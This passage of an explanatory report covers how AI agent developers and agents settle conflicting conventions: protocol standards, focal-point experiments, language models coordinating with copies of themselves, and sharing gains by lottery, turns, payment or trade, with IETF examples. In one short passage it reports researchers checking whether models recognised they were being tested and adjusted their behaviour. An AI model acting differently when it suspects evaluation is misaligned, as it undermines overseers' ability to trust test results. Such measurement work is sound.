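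But a merger doesn't prove indifference. In the game about how long an offer binds, a developer accepts the rule it likes less because a payoff of 2 is better than 0. IBM may likewise have preferred its own format but concluded that it couldn't win against one backed by Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The public announcements are promotional and can't settle this. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes the merger in a single sentence, as progress towards one shared standard. It would help more to know whether IBM asked for changes to A2A in return, and how much its customers had already built on the old format.

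The companies do care who controls the format. According to the foundation's announcement, A2A's 150 or more partners include direct competitors, and such breadth "only holds together under governance that no single participant controls." Whoever controls a format decides which features to add and when, and can time them to suit its own products. So Google's rivals could have no preference between two sets of message fields in 2025 and still refuse a format that Google could change on its own in 2027. Google removed this objection by giving up sole control. Payment protocols are harder to settle this way, and companies back competing ones for checkout.

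### Translating or negotiating instead

Developers can sometimes avoid choosing one format for everyone. A2A allows several ways of sending a message, and Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, explain that a task means the same thing whichever method the agents use. Each agent can publish an Agent Card, a file listing its skills, the versions it supports, its security requirements and the connection methods it accepts. An agent that wants to hand over work reads the other's card and picks a method that both support. The card can also list extensions, which add rules for a particular trade. If an extension is marked as required, both agents must understand it before they begin.

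Agora, a protocol that researchers at the University of Oxford proposed in 2024, leaves more of the choice to the agents. They can start in ordinary language, agree on a written description of a format, and then use that format for routine messages. For example, two agents could agree on a format for delivery times that no committee had considered.

Negotiation still relies on a smaller convention. A2A agents need a common layout for the card and a known address where they can find it, and Agora's agents need a way to exchange the first message and refer to the format they chose. The lists on two agents' cards also have to overlap. If one agent accepts only calendar strings and the other only counts of seconds, they can detect the mismatch by reading the cards but can't resolve it that way.

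Agents that use different formats could rely on translators, but the number needed grows quickly with the number of formats. Ten formats need 90 one-way translators if each converts directly to every other. Converting through a common format takes only 20, but then everyone has to agree on that format. A language model could translate occasional messages without anyone writing a converter, but each conversion would use compute and might contain a mistake, so this would be wasteful for millions of identical messages.

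Agents can translate between formats instead of agreeing on one when the receiver can tell which format it has been sent, the conversion loses nothing, and the work is small for the number of messages involved. A receiver can easily tell a calendar string from a ten-digit count of seconds, but the date 04/05/2026 is ambiguous. It means 5 April in the United States and 4 May in Britain, so a translator has to know which the sender meant.

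Some questions have to be settled before the agents meet. If a connection drops during a task, the two agents can't use it to negotiate who should reconnect. Like the telephone callers in Oberlin, both may try at once or both may wait unless they already have a rule. Two delivery robots with half a second to decide which way to swerve also need a rule in advance.

### Getting stuck with a poor answer

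The quick methods can leave everyone with a worse format than they could have. Suppose developers have adopted a format worth 1 a year to each of them, and someone then designs one worth 1.2. Switching costs each developer 0.4. If they all switched together, they would recover the cost in two years and gain from then on. But a developer that switches alone pays 0.4 and can no longer exchange messages with anyone, so they all keep the old format even though none of them prefers it.

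This is a reason to make the first answer easy to replace, not to deliberate longer at the start, because early discussion often can't reveal which problems will matter in use. Each message can carry a version number so that agents know which rules to apply. If agents can support two versions at once, a developer can add the new version without losing contact with agents that have only the old one. A2A's first stable version included version negotiation and a migration path for early adopters.

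Supporting two versions indefinitely would bring back the problems of having two formats, so the developers also need a public date for dropping the old one. Choosing that date is another pure coordination question, and almost any date will do if it leaves everyone enough time to switch. But a developer with thousands of old devices in the field may need far longer than the others, and would then care which date is chosen.

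## How people and language models do when each prefers a different answer

Focal points work well when nobody minds which answer is chosen. Most experiments since 2008 contradict Schelling's view that they also work when people do mind. He reasoned that both sides lose everything if they fail to match, so they have to take whatever answer stands out. If he were right, and three days were the more obvious period in the offer game, the seller's developer would build it in without discussion, although it prefers an hour.

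### A dispute over ten cents

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, asked people to imagine that they and a University of Chicago student would each go to either the Sears Tower or the AT&T Building across the street, without talking first. If they went to the same building, each would get $100. The tower was the obvious choice, and 90% of 60 people chose it, so two people drawn at random would match 82% of the time. The researchers then changed the payoffs so that one player would get slightly more if they met at the tower, and the other if they met at the AT&T Building. Only 60% of 99 people chose the tower in this version. If both players chose it at that rate, they would match 52% of the time, compared with 50% if they tossed coins.

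The money in that game was imaginary, but another game paid winners real money. According to the instructions in the *Web Appendix to “The Power of Focal Points is Limited”*, two members of a class each choose X or Y and earn nothing unless they match. In the equal version, either match pays both of them $5. In the unequal versions, X pays one player more and Y pays the other more. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) reports the match rates. The table gives these rates along with each player's share in dispute and how confident a player must be in the other before giving way.

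| Payoffs for a match | Share in dispute | Confidence needed to give way | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 0% | 50% | 64% |
| $5.10 and $5 | 2% | 50.5% | 38% |
| $6 and $5 | 17% | 54.5% | 46% |
| $10 and $5 | 50% | 67% | 47% |

For the smallest inequality, the share in dispute is (5.10 − 5)/(5.10 − 0), or about 2%. The players did worse in that case than they would have by tossing coins.

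Ten cents gives a player almost no reason to switch. When the payoffs were equal, 76% of people chose X. Anyone who expected others to keep choosing X should have chosen it too, even if Y paid them ten cents more. The ten cents must have mattered mainly by making people less sure what the other player would do.

At $5.10, the players who would earn more from X chose it less often than those who would earn more from Y, so greed can't explain the mismatches. Assuming equal numbers in the two roles, the match rate implies that only about a quarter of the first group chose X, compared with about three-quarters of the second. Most players chose the option that paid their partner more, and so failed to match. With $6 or $10 at stake, about 60% on each side chose the option that paid them more, and pairs failed to match when both players did this.

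*The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* suggests an explanation based on level-k reasoning, a theory in which people think only a few steps ahead about each other. A level-0 player leans towards the answer that pays it more. A level-1 player expects a level-0 partner and chooses the best reply. Suppose level-0 players choose their favourite 53% of the time. When the favourite pays $5.10, a level-1 player gives way, because it needs to be only 50.5% sure that its partner will insist. When the favourite pays $6, it would need to be 54.5% sure, so it insists. Two level-1 players therefore both give way in the $5.10 game and both insist in the $6 game.

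This reproduces the odd reversal only if level-0 players choose their favourite between 50.5% and 54.5% of the time. Level-1 players must also outnumber level-2 players, who expect level-1 partners and so would do the opposite at each payoff.

### What makes conflict more or less damaging

Larger stakes don't seem to help when people prefer different answers. Melanie Parravano and Odile Poulsen (2015) ran similar games with all the payoffs divided by ten or multiplied by three. According to Isoni and colleagues, higher stakes made people more likely to choose the obvious answer when their interests coincided, but not when they conflicted. The share in dispute was the same at every scale, so a developer has little reason to expect agreement just because a lot of money depends on matching.

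In a 2019 experiment that the same survey describes, some players knew their own payoffs but not the other player's, so they couldn't tell whether their interests conflicted. They chose the obvious answer less often than players who knew there was a conflict. Two developers who keep their preferences private to avoid an argument may therefore find it harder to choose the same answer.

In a battle of the sexes, players prefer different answers and also earn different amounts whenever they match. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *The Pizza Night Game*, separated the two effects with a game in which a couple must meet at one of two pizzerias. The wife enjoys pizza more than the husband does, but neither cares which pizzeria they go to. The game has the same structure as the timestamp game in which either format is worth 10 to A and 1 to B. People matched more often in the pizza game than in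 the battle of the sexes, even when the payoffs were 17 and 4, but less often than with equal payoffs. Most of the drop in matching therefore came from the conflict over answers, and a little came from unequal payoffs.

A more obvious focal point can recover some of the lost matches. In *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022) showed 210 people pictures of pies with one red slice and one or more white ones. Paired players earned money only if they chose the same slice. The red slice stands out more among ten white slices than beside one.

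| Payoffs for a match | Share in dispute | Match rate, two slices | Match rate, eleven slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 0% | 58% | 85% |
| 10.1 and 10 | 1% | 50% | 61% |
| 15 and 6 | 60% | 49% | 57% |

In this experiment, the presence of conflict mattered much more than its size. With eleven slices, a 1% dispute reduced the match rate by 24 percentage points, and raising the disputed share to 60% reduced it by only four more.

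Other experiments show a steadier decline. In a 2013 study by Isoni and colleagues, included in the survey, two players sat on opposite sides of a board and each claimed one of two discs. If they claimed the same one, neither earned anything. Taking the nearer disc was the obvious rule. With equal discs, players earned 84% of the available money. With discs worth 6 and 5 they earned 65%, with 8 and 3 they earned 51%, and with 10 and 1 they earned 37%. When neither disc was clearly nearer to either player, the figures for the three unequal pairs were 49%, 46% and 35%. Having a nearer disc raised earnings considerably when a sixth of each player's gain was in dispute, but hardly at all when nine-tenths was. A tiny dispute can undo a focal point, but whether it does seems to depend on how the problem looks to the players.

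People can also learn to rely on a focal point. In a second experiment by Rojo Arjona and colleagues, 98 people saw all four types of pie, mixed together. With two slices and payoffs of 10.1 and 10, 85% of them chose red, compared with 54% of the people who had only seen two-slice pies. If both players in a pair chose red at the higher rate, about three-quarters of pairs would match. The researchers think people noticed the rule where it was obvious and then applied it where it wasn't. Participants saw no results until the end, so they weren't just repeating what had worked. Developers who already follow the same standards body on harmless questions might likewise follow it on a slightly disputed one, although an experiment with students choosing slices of pie is weak evidence for that.

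Companies usually make such choices in teams, which may help them coordinate a little. In a 2019 study by Stefania Sitzia and Jiwei Zheng, also in the survey, pairs of people deciding together chose the focal answer more often than individuals did, especially when the payoffs differed only slightly.

### One side makes a proposal

Russell Cooper and colleagues published results on a battle of the sexes game in 1993. A match paid 600 points to the player whose favourite prevailed and 200 to the other, so two-thirds of each player's highest payoff depended on whose favourite they matched on. Isoni and colleagues report that pairs reached the first player's favourite in 19% of cases when neither player could send a message, and in 96% when the first player could send a single message about what it planned to do.

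The message didn't bind the sender. But a player who has announced its favourite and expects to be believed has no reason to choose anything else. The other player earns 200 by believing the message and nothing by holding out for its own favourite. As with an early commitment in the offer game, the side that moves first gets the whole disputed part of the gain. If both players announce their favourites at the same time, they have the same problem as before.

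Weaker signals worked too. In one version, the first player chose first, but the second player didn't see the choice. Pairs still reached the first player's favourite in 62% of cases. In another version, the first player could call off the game and give both players 100 points, less than either would get from any match. With this option available, the figure was 63%. Neither change gave the second player any information about the first player's choice, so the improvement probably came from singling out one player. Two developers could do the same with any visible difference between them, such as which one published its specification first.

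People may decide who gives way by a difference that nobody would defend using, such as gender. In Swedish experiments by Hakan Holm, both men and women insisted on their own favourite more often when they knew that the other player was a woman. This helped mixed pairs to match, at the women's expense, but made it harder for two women to match. Similarly, if agents learn to give way to whichever company is larger or better known, they could match more often, but smaller or lesser-known companies could keep losing.

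Longer discussion changes what people pay attention to. In a 2014 version of the disc game, players had 90 seconds to make and revise claims while seeing each other's. They rarely left money unclaimed, and they tried to keep the shares as equal as possible. Closeness mattered mainly when the shares had to be unequal, by influencing who got the larger one.

### Language models playing copies of themselves

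Cobben and colleagues, who sorted AI risks into games, also gave their stories to 15 language models. In the 141 stories with a battle-of-the-sexes structure, where each side prefers a different shared answer, copies of the same model matched 47% of the time on average without communicating. In pure coordination stories, they matched 80% of the time.

Two agents choosing at random between two answers would match 50% of the time, so the 47% average is about as good as chance. But the models differed widely, with Claude 4.5 Opus matching in 68% of cases and GPT-5 Nano in only 23%. Those two scores can be distinguished from chance, but most of the scores near 50% can't, because repeated runs of the same model typically differed by 3 to 9 percentage points.

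Suppose each copy chooses its own favourite with probability p, whichever side it is on. The copies match only if one insists and the other gives way, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). This is never more than 50%. A match rate of 23% would result if both copies insisted about 87% of the time, or if both gave way that often. To reach 68%, the copies must have used something that distinguished one side, or one answer, from the other. The stories contain many such details. For example, one answer might sound safer or more usual, or one side might seem to have a better claim.

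Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, removed the stories and showed 13 models plain tables of payoffs. They told each copy that it was playing another copy of the same model and should maximise its own reward. Each copy then stated how likely it was to choose each answer. The researchers compared the resulting total payoff, a, with three others. N is the total in the worst equilibrium that treats the players alike, O is the best possible total, and W is the worst possible total. The score is

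(a − N)/(O − N) if a is at least N, and (a − N)/(N − W) if it is less.

A score of 1 therefore means that the copies did as well as possible, 0 that they did as well as the equilibrium, and −1 that they did as badly as possible. One of the paper's examples has the same payoffs as the offer game. The mixed equilibrium gives each player 1.2, so N is 2.4, while O is 5 and W is 0. Two copies tossing coins would get 2.5 in total and score 0.04, while two that always insisted would score −1.

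Both hosted models, which run on a company's servers, scored above the equilibrium in nearly every type of game. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best total in five of the seven types. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the battle of the sexes and two games about cooperation, and at least 0.86 in the other four. Scores from 0.47 to 0.60 would mean matching roughly 72% to 79% of the time under the offer game's payoffs.

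The 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download, were much smaller and their results varied more. Some scored well below zero in the battle of the sexes. Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88, which in the offer game would mean matching about 6% of the time. The larger open-weight models didn't consistently do better than the smaller ones.

### Why identical reasoning produces a mismatch

Thinking alike helps two copies of a model in the timestamp game. In the offer game they also have to choose the same period, but one has to insist on the period it prefers and the other has to give way. Two copies that have mirror-image payoffs and reason the same way will tend to both insist or both give way.

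Suppose each copy reasons that 3 is more than 2 and chooses its favourite. The buyer's agent chooses three days, the seller's agent chooses an hour, and the trade fails. If each instead predicts that the other will choose its own favourite, both give way, and the trade fails again. If they think one step further, each expects the other to give way, so both insist on their favourites and the trade still fails. More steps don't help as long as both copies take the same number. The people in the X and Y game seem to have had a similar problem at $5.10.

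Repeating the game doesn't automatically solve the problem either. If both copies insist in one round and each responds to the failure by switching, both give way in the next. They need some randomness, or some difference in what they have seen, before one can insist while the other gives way.

The two copies could match at once by using a rule based on something both can see that treats them differently, such as "use Player 1's favourite". Sinishaw and colleagues blame the failures partly on the lack of a player number to break the tie. But their procedure assigns the copies the roles of Player 1 and Player 2, so a model that thought of this rule could have used it. The hosted models may have done so, or they may have favoured a particular position in the table, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

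### Letting the models talk

One message nearly eliminated mismatches between people. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) tested whether being able to talk is also enough for language models, using GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick in English, Arabic and Vietnamese. A match gave one agent 10 and the other 7, so 30% of each agent's gain was in dispute. Some pairs played once and others played ten rounds. In half of the experiments, each agent sent the other one message before every choice.

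The messages didn't reliably help. In Vietnamese, Llama agents earned at least as much with messages as without. In English and Arabic, they often did slightly better without them, especially when they played only once. Without messages, GPT-4o went from almost complete mismatch in the early rounds to moderate success. With messages, it improved less and stayed at a lower level. The researchers ran each combination of settings only ten times, and the margins of error are too wide to conclude that messages do harm.

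Llama's messages averaged more than 400 characters in one-round games in English, so the agents had room to make a proposal. The difference probably arose because both agents wrote one, whereas in Cooper's experiment only the first player could speak, so there was never a rival proposal. When both agents can argue for their own favourite, one of them still has to give way, and courteous messages may leave each thinking that the other has agreed to give way. A rule about who proposes first may therefore be more useful than a better channel for messages.

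Buscemi and colleagues also told each agent to be either cooperative or selfish, without telling it the other agent's instruction. Selfish pairs earned less. Businesses often tell an agent to get the best result for its customer, which is closer to the selfish instruction, though they don't intend it to stop the agent from completing a trade.

### From copies to rival developers

Self-play made agents look better than they were in the lever game and Hanabi, but it can make them look worse when interests conflict. Suppose one developer's agent insists on its preferred answer 90% of the time, and another developer's agent gives way 90% of the time. Two agents match when one insists and the other gives way, so each agent matches a copy of itself in only 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases. The two agents match each other in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases.

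The developers wouldn't benefit equally. With the payoffs of the offer game, the insistent agent's developer would earn an average of 2.45 and the other 1.65. The second developer would still earn much more than the 0.45 it would get if both agents usually insisted, so it might reasonably leave its agent alone. If it retrained the agent to insist as well, both developers would earn less. How often agents match doesn't show this inequality, so a test should also record whose favourite they match on.

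There is some evidence that developers' models differ in this way. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games against copies of themselves, each other and fixed strategies. Their coordination rates were fairly similar, from 62% to 85%. But their cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

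The Nash demand game is a closer comparison than the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating isn't the same as giving way. Two players each demand a share of a sum, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than the whole. The battle of the sexes is like a version with only two possible splits. Affonso found that Anthropic's models demanded between 32% and 41%, while OpenAI's newest models demanded more. Models that cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma did not generally demand less when playing other models, so behavior in one game doesn't reliably predict behavior in the other. The demand game also lets two agents that each demand 40% both get their share, leaving 20% of the sum unclaimed. In the offer game they would have to choose between insisting and giving way, and modest agents might both give way.

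The differences also change quickly. The cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while that of Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A developer that has tested its agent against a rival's model may need to test it again when the rival updates that model, even if neither company has changed its policy on offers.

### From payoff tables to deployed agents

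Deployed agents rarely see their payoffs in a table. They have a user's request, a developer's instructions and perhaps some earlier messages, and must infer from these that the other side wants a different answer. This could make matching harder, because an agent may not notice the conflict. But it could also make matching easier, because real situations have many details that single out one answer. For example, a seller's published terms might set quotes to expire after an hour, or the buyer's agent might have written first.

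The stories used by Cobben and colleagues are closer to real use, although GPT-5.1 wrote them to fit the games. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so the researchers had another model read the reasoning of ten of the models. It found signs of such recognition in only 0.34% of samples. A model could recognise a test without writing so in its reasoning, but the low figure makes it unlikely that most of the models were openly adjusting their behaviour for a test. The results will still date quickly, since providers withdrew two of the 15 models before the researchers could repeat their runs.

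Most of these games also have only two players, whereas a convention about offers would involve many buyers and sellers. Sinishaw and colleagues tested larger groups, but not in a battle of the sexes or with the hosted models. In the team version of their coordination game, Gemma 4 e4B scored 0.13 with two possible actions and −0.12 with three, but adding actions made little difference in the two-player games. Good results from pairs of agents may therefore not extend to a whole market.

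The experiments are most informative about situations no specification covers, where agents have to choose on the spot. Developers deciding what to build have more time than the agents, and they can talk, put things in writing and involve other people. They can also divide the gain in ways these games exclude, since a player choosing between X and Y can't offer to pay the other to give way.

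## Sharing the gain by lottery, turns, payment or trade

In the offer game, each developer gets 3 if both choose its favourite period and 2 if both choose the other's. If they choose separately, each can expect only 1.2. They can do much better by tossing a coin, taking turns, paying each other or trading concessions on this question and another.

### Why the loser of a coin toss complies

Suppose the developers agree that heads means three days and tails means an hour, and both can see the coin. Their choices always match, and each gets 3 half the time and 2 the other half, an average of 2.5. If the coin lands on tails, the buyer's developer expects the seller's agent to use an hour, so it gets 2 by doing the same and 0 by insisting on three days.

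The economist Robert Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, introduced the general idea, now known as correlated equilibrium. Forges and Ray (2024), in a review that reuses Aumann's title, describe it in a way that comes down to four steps:

1. A device outside the game picks a result at random.
2. Each player learns something about the result, though not necessarily all of it.
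3. Each player has a plan for what to do given what it has learned.
4. The plans form a correlated equilibrium if no player could gain by departing from its own plan while the others keep to theirs.

Everyone sees the whole result of a public coin flip, but players can sometimes do better when each learns only part of the result. In one of Aumann's examples, the best the players can do in an ordinary equilibrium is 4⅔ each. Suppose a device picks A, B or C with equal probability, and the first player learns only whether it picked A, while the second learns only whether it picked C. Their plans give payoffs of (7, 2) after A, (6, 6) after B and (2, 7) after C, so each averages 5. The second player would switch to another action if it knew the device had picked A, because it would then get 3 instead of 2. The developers in the offer game don't need this secrecy, because both matches are already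 equilibria with the highest possible total.

A visible coin helps only if each developer expects the other to follow it. If one ignores the coin and always builds in its favourite, the other should ignore it too. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) proves that players must end up in a correlated equilibrium if they start from the same probabilities and it is common knowledge that they maximise their expected payoffs. But the uncoordinated play that gives each developer 1.2 is also a correlated equilibrium, so rationality alone doesn't guarantee the 2.5 they would each expect from using the coin. They have to agree beforehand to use the coin and on what heads means. If the coin is fair, choosing what heads means is a pure coordination problem, because either meaning gives both developers the same expected payoff.

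In experiments, people usually follow the recommendations of such devices. Forges and Ray report that players in a game of Chicken followed about 75% of recommendations that formed a correlated equilibrium and 53% of those that didn't. In games like battle of the sexes, people followed recommendations less often when the payoffs were more unequal or when they lost less by ignoring the recommendation. They also coordinated better when the signal named an action than when it was a code, so a device for agents should probably announce "three days" instead of "heads".

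The toss can fail if the loser has a fallback that is better than complying. Suppose the buyer's developer can get 2.2 by sending its users to other sellers. It would agree to a toss worth 2.5 on average, but if it lost, it would take the 2.2 instead of complying for 2. This would raise its average to 2.6 and leave the seller's developer with an average of 1. The seller's developer should therefore find out the other side's fallback before agreeing to toss.

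### Turns, payments and trades

The developers could instead use the long period for odd-numbered deals and the short one for even-numbered deals. Each developer again averages 2.5, without depending on luck. But this works only if the deals are of similar size, because otherwise the buyer's developer can save its largest purchases for its own turns. Tossing a coin after the size of the deal is known would prevent this.

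Stastny and colleagues included a looser form of turn-taking in a simulated game. Two players collect coins on a grid, some of which they can collect only together. The total payoff is highest if they always collect these shared coins, but then one player benefits more. Under a fairer arrangement, the player that benefits less can sometimes take a coin for itself without the other retaliating.

With a payment, neither developer has to wait for its turn. If they always use the long period and the buyer's developer pays the seller's developer 0.5, each ends up with 2.5 (3 − 0.5 and 2 + 0.5). If they always use the short period, the seller's developer pays instead. In the earlier dollar version of the game, the payment is 50 cents per quote.

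A payment can also make a better outcome acceptable to the side that would lose from it. In Kalai and Kalai's beach town example, moving to the airport costs the second hot-dog seller $20 a day but earns the first seller an extra $300. If they tossed a coin to decide, half the time the second seller would stay put and the two would miss a combined gain of $280 a day. If the second seller moves and the first pays them between $20 and $300 a day, both are better off.

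Developers who can't pay each other can trade across questions. Suppose they also disagree about when a buyer must pay, and a mismatch on either question is worth nothing. The buyer's developer cares more about the offer period, and the seller's developer cares more about the payment date.

| Question | Buyer's favourite | Seller's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| How long does an offer bind? | Three days: 4, 2 | An hour: 2, 3 |
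| When must the buyer pay? | In thirty days: 3, 2 | At once: 2, 4 |

If the developers toss a coin for each question, the buyer's developer expects 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 and the seller's expects 2.5 + 3 = 5.5. If each instead gets its way on the question it cares about more, offers bind for three days and buyers pay at once. The buyer's developer then gets 4 + 2 = 6 and the seller's gets 2 + 4 = 6, so both do better than by tossing coins.

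The gain from trading comes from the developers caring about different things. If both questions had the payoffs of the original offer game, a trade would give each developer 3 + 2 = 5, the same as the average from two tosses. They might still prefer the trade because it removes the risk of losing both tosses.

### What the agents need

Two agents can toss a coin without trusting each other or a third party. Each picks a secret random number and sends the other a hash of it, a short code from which the other can't work out the number. Once both have the hashes, they reveal their numbers and check each one against its hash. An even total means three days and an odd one means an hour. Neither agent can steer the result, because each had to fix its own number before seeing the other's.

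The agent that reveals its number second learns the result first. If it has lost, it could pretend that its connection failed and ask for another toss. The rules can prevent this by treating a failure to reveal as a loss. Using the quote's reference number to decide the toss would be simpler, but then the seller's agent could generate reference numbers until one gave it an hour.

To take turns, both agents need a shared record of their deals. If one has counted seven deals and the other eight, perhaps because a message went missing, they will mismatch in every later deal until somebody corrects the count. Writing the deal's number into each quote avoids this. Agents also can't be relied on to start taking turns without a rule, since two copies that both switch after a failure will fail again.

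Payments need a common currency and a cheap way to transfer it. The fee for sending 50 cents after every quote might be more than 50 cents, so the developers could settle up monthly or adjust the price of the goods.

A trade requires someone with the authority to give way on one question in return for a concession on another. The people who decide how long quotes stay binding may have no say over payment terms, and a standards group's charter may cover only one of the two. Agents could trade on the spot only if their developers had given them discretion over both questions and told them how much each was worth. Developers have to prepare for this before deployment because, as Stastny and colleagues point out, companies may train their negotiating systems separately and release them without coordinating.

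### Conventions that last for years

How long an offer binds can vary from one deal to the next, provided the agents can tell which period applies. Other conventions are built into stored files and installed software, which are expensive to change. Suppose each developer gets 3 from a year under its own favourite rule and 2 from a year under the other's, and each switch costs each developer 0.4. If they switch every year, each averages 2.5 − 0.4 = 2.1, barely more than the 2 it would get by accepting the other's favourite permanently. If switching cost more than 0.5, each would be better off accepting the other's favourite. Five-year turns would cut the cost to 0.08 a year, but one developer would have to wait five years for its turn and trust the other to switch.

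The developers could toss a coin once and keep the result. Each expects 25 over ten years before the toss, but afterwards one expects 30 and the other 20. The loser still does better by complying, but it has a reason to reopen the question whenever someone revises the standard. A payment of 0.5 a year from the winner to the loser would keep the division equal. If there are many similar disputes, a separate toss for each also helps. Over 25 disputes, each developer's average would typically be within about 0.1 of 2.5.

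IANA (2003), the body that assigns internet names and numbers, used a lottery to choose the prefix for the coded form of domain names with characters outside the basic Latin alphabet, and announced the choice in a message to the IETF. It first reduced the options to 18 two-letter codes, leaving out letters that people might confuse with digits. On 30 January it published the procedure and invited comments. On 11 February it applied a published formula to the previous day's trading volumes for 12 named stocks, taken from the *Wall Street Journal*, to select the eleventh code on the list. The prefix has been "xn--" ever since. Anyone with the newspaper could repeat the calculation, and nobody objected to it.

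No company had a favourite code, so this wasn't a distributive conflict in the usual sense. Hardie (2004), in *Alternative Decision Making Processes for Consensus-Blocked Decisions in the IETF*, explains that the group needed a random choice because the decision involved early access to a scarce resource. Anyone who learned the prefix early could have registered valuable names before others. In June 2025, people who run domain name systems were still asking on a mailing list why the prefix was "xn--", and Jeff (2025), in *xn--*, replied that the codes seemed to have been chosen arbitrarily. A lottery for a lasting convention should leave a record that people can find decades later.

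IETF participants were less willing to use a lottery when they cared about the result. WebRTC, which lets browsers make video calls to each other, needed a codec (a method of compressing video) that every browser would support. The main candidates were VP8, which Google backed, and H.264, which Cisco and others backed. According to slides from an IETF meeting, participants largely agreed that they wanted a mandatory codec but appeared "too entrenched" to choose one. *WebRTC Video Codec Decision is… NO DECISION* (Pascual, 2013) reports that Google's speaker at a meeting that November agreed that the issue was who owned the technology, not the technology itself.

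Cisco had just offered to release free H.264 software and pay the patent fees itself, which was close to a payment for agreement. Google's speaker said this didn't change the situation much, and the meeting ended without a decision. One participant proposed tossing a coin under Hardie's procedures. In *Alternative consensus and MTI video codecs*, Roach (2013) objected that random selection was for things like a domain prefix, whereas there were real arguments for both codecs. He preferred to let outside reviewers decide.

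Roach had a point, because a coin toss gives both options the same chance even when one is worth more in total. In the offer game, with users counted, the long period is worth 9 in total and the short one 6, so a toss yields 1.5 less on average than choosing the long period. But Hardie's procedures allowed a group to choose among complete proposals by lot in extraordinary circumstances, if the IETF's steering group approved.

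Any of these procedures also needed the group's consent. In *Proposed Video Selection Process*, Westerlund (2013) wrote on behalf of the chairs, including Hardie, that they no longer expected the group to accept outside reviewers. They proposed a ranked vote instead. A week later, in *Alternative decision process in RTCWeb* (2013), Ted Lemon suggested asking the group whether it would accept a coin toss. In the same discussion, Joel (2013) recalled that an earlier group had published two rival protocols as experiments and chosen between them years later, once it knew the results.

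In the end, browsers had to support both codecs. *WebRTC Video Processing and Codec Requirements* (Roach, 2016), the standard, requires the same of other WebRTC video software, but the group planned to make one codec optional there if the other became royalty-free. Everyone had to build both, but neither side had to give up the codec it preferred. Developers can't settle the offer question this way, because a single quote can't expire after both an hour and three days.

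These cases suggest that it is hard to persuade companies to accept a lottery in standards work when they have a lot at stake. The cases don't show how common payments and trades are, since companies can arrange those privately and published minutes wouldn't record them.

### When parties exaggerate their stakes

A fair payment, unlike a coin toss, depends on how much each side stands to lose. Suppose the developers adopt the long period, and the buyer's developer pays enough to leave them equal. If the seller's developer claims that the long period is worth only 1 to it instead of 2, the payment rises from 0.5 to (3 − 1)/2 = 1. The seller's developer actually ends up with 3 and the buyer's developer with 2. The buyer's developer has the same reason to understate its own payoff, and arguing about the numbers can easily take longer than arguing about the offer period would have.

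One remedy is to let one side name the payment and the other choose who makes it. Suppose the seller's developer names 1. The buyer's developer can then take the long period and pay 1, which leaves it with 2, or accept the short period and receive 1, which leaves it with 3. It chooses the short period, so the seller's developer ends up with 3 − 1 = 2. If the seller's developer had named 0.5, it would have ended up with 2.5 whichever period the buyer's developer chose. If it knows how much the other side cares, it can sometimes name a slightly higher payment, but not one so high that the other side would rather receive it than pay it.

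The developers can also base payments on losses that both can check. The buyer's developer could pay for each item that the seller set aside and failed to sell, instead of accepting a claim about the cost of three-day quotes.

Trades limit exaggeration in a different way, because a party can't claim to care most about everything. Suppose each developer names the question it cares about more and gets its way on that one, but if both name the same question, they toss a coin for each question. The buyer's developer would lower its own expected payoff from 6 to 5.5 by falsely naming the payment date, because the seller's developer names it too.

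A buyer's developer that doesn't care when it pays could still pretend to want thirty days to pay, then drop the demand in exchange for the long offer period. The seller's developer would then make a real concession and get nothing in return. But the trick can backfire if the seller's developer grants the thirty days and keeps the short offer period.

Some parties pretend that they can't comply. *Incomplete Information in Repeated Coordination Games* (Rasmusen, 2017) studies games in which one player has a small chance of being able to make only one move. A player without this limitation can pretend to have it, so that others follow its lead. This can help players coordinate, but Rasmusen finds that it makes repeated battle of the sexes less efficient. In the offer game, the seller's developer might try to avoid taking turns or honouring a lost toss by claiming that its software can't hold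 stock for more than an hour. The developers could guard against this by requiring each side to show, before the coin toss, that its agent works with both periods.

Parties can improve their odds in a lottery by adding entries. If the draw is among written proposals and the seller's side submits three versions of the one-hour rule against a single three-day proposal, the seller's side wins 75% of the time. Hardie warned that people might game the alternative procedures. One of them picks a random volunteer to make the decision, and accepts only people who contributed to the group during the previous year. This keeps out last-minute recruits, but a company with many regular participants still has better odds. Drawing between the two rules, each with a fixed half chance, removes the advantage of extra proposals and extra people.

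## When developers disagree about what is fair

A fair coin settles the offer game because the developers' positions are symmetric. Suppose instead that the long period is worth 4 to the buyer's developer and 1 to the seller's, while the short one is worth 2 to each. A mismatch still leaves both with 0. Stastny and colleagues use these payoffs to show how the agents of two developers who both want to be fair can fail to match.

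The buyer's developer can point out that the long period produces more in total. The seller's developer can reply that the short period leaves nobody with a payoff of only 1. They are using different welfare functions, which are rules that rank outcomes by combining the parties' payoffs. If they train their agents separately on these rules, the agents will insist on different periods, even though neither developer is greedy.

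### Four ways to rank the answers

| Welfare function | Long period (4, 1) | Short period (2, 2) | Fair coin (3, 1.5) | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the payoffs | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | Long |
| Smallest payoff | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | Short |
| Nash product | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | Coin |
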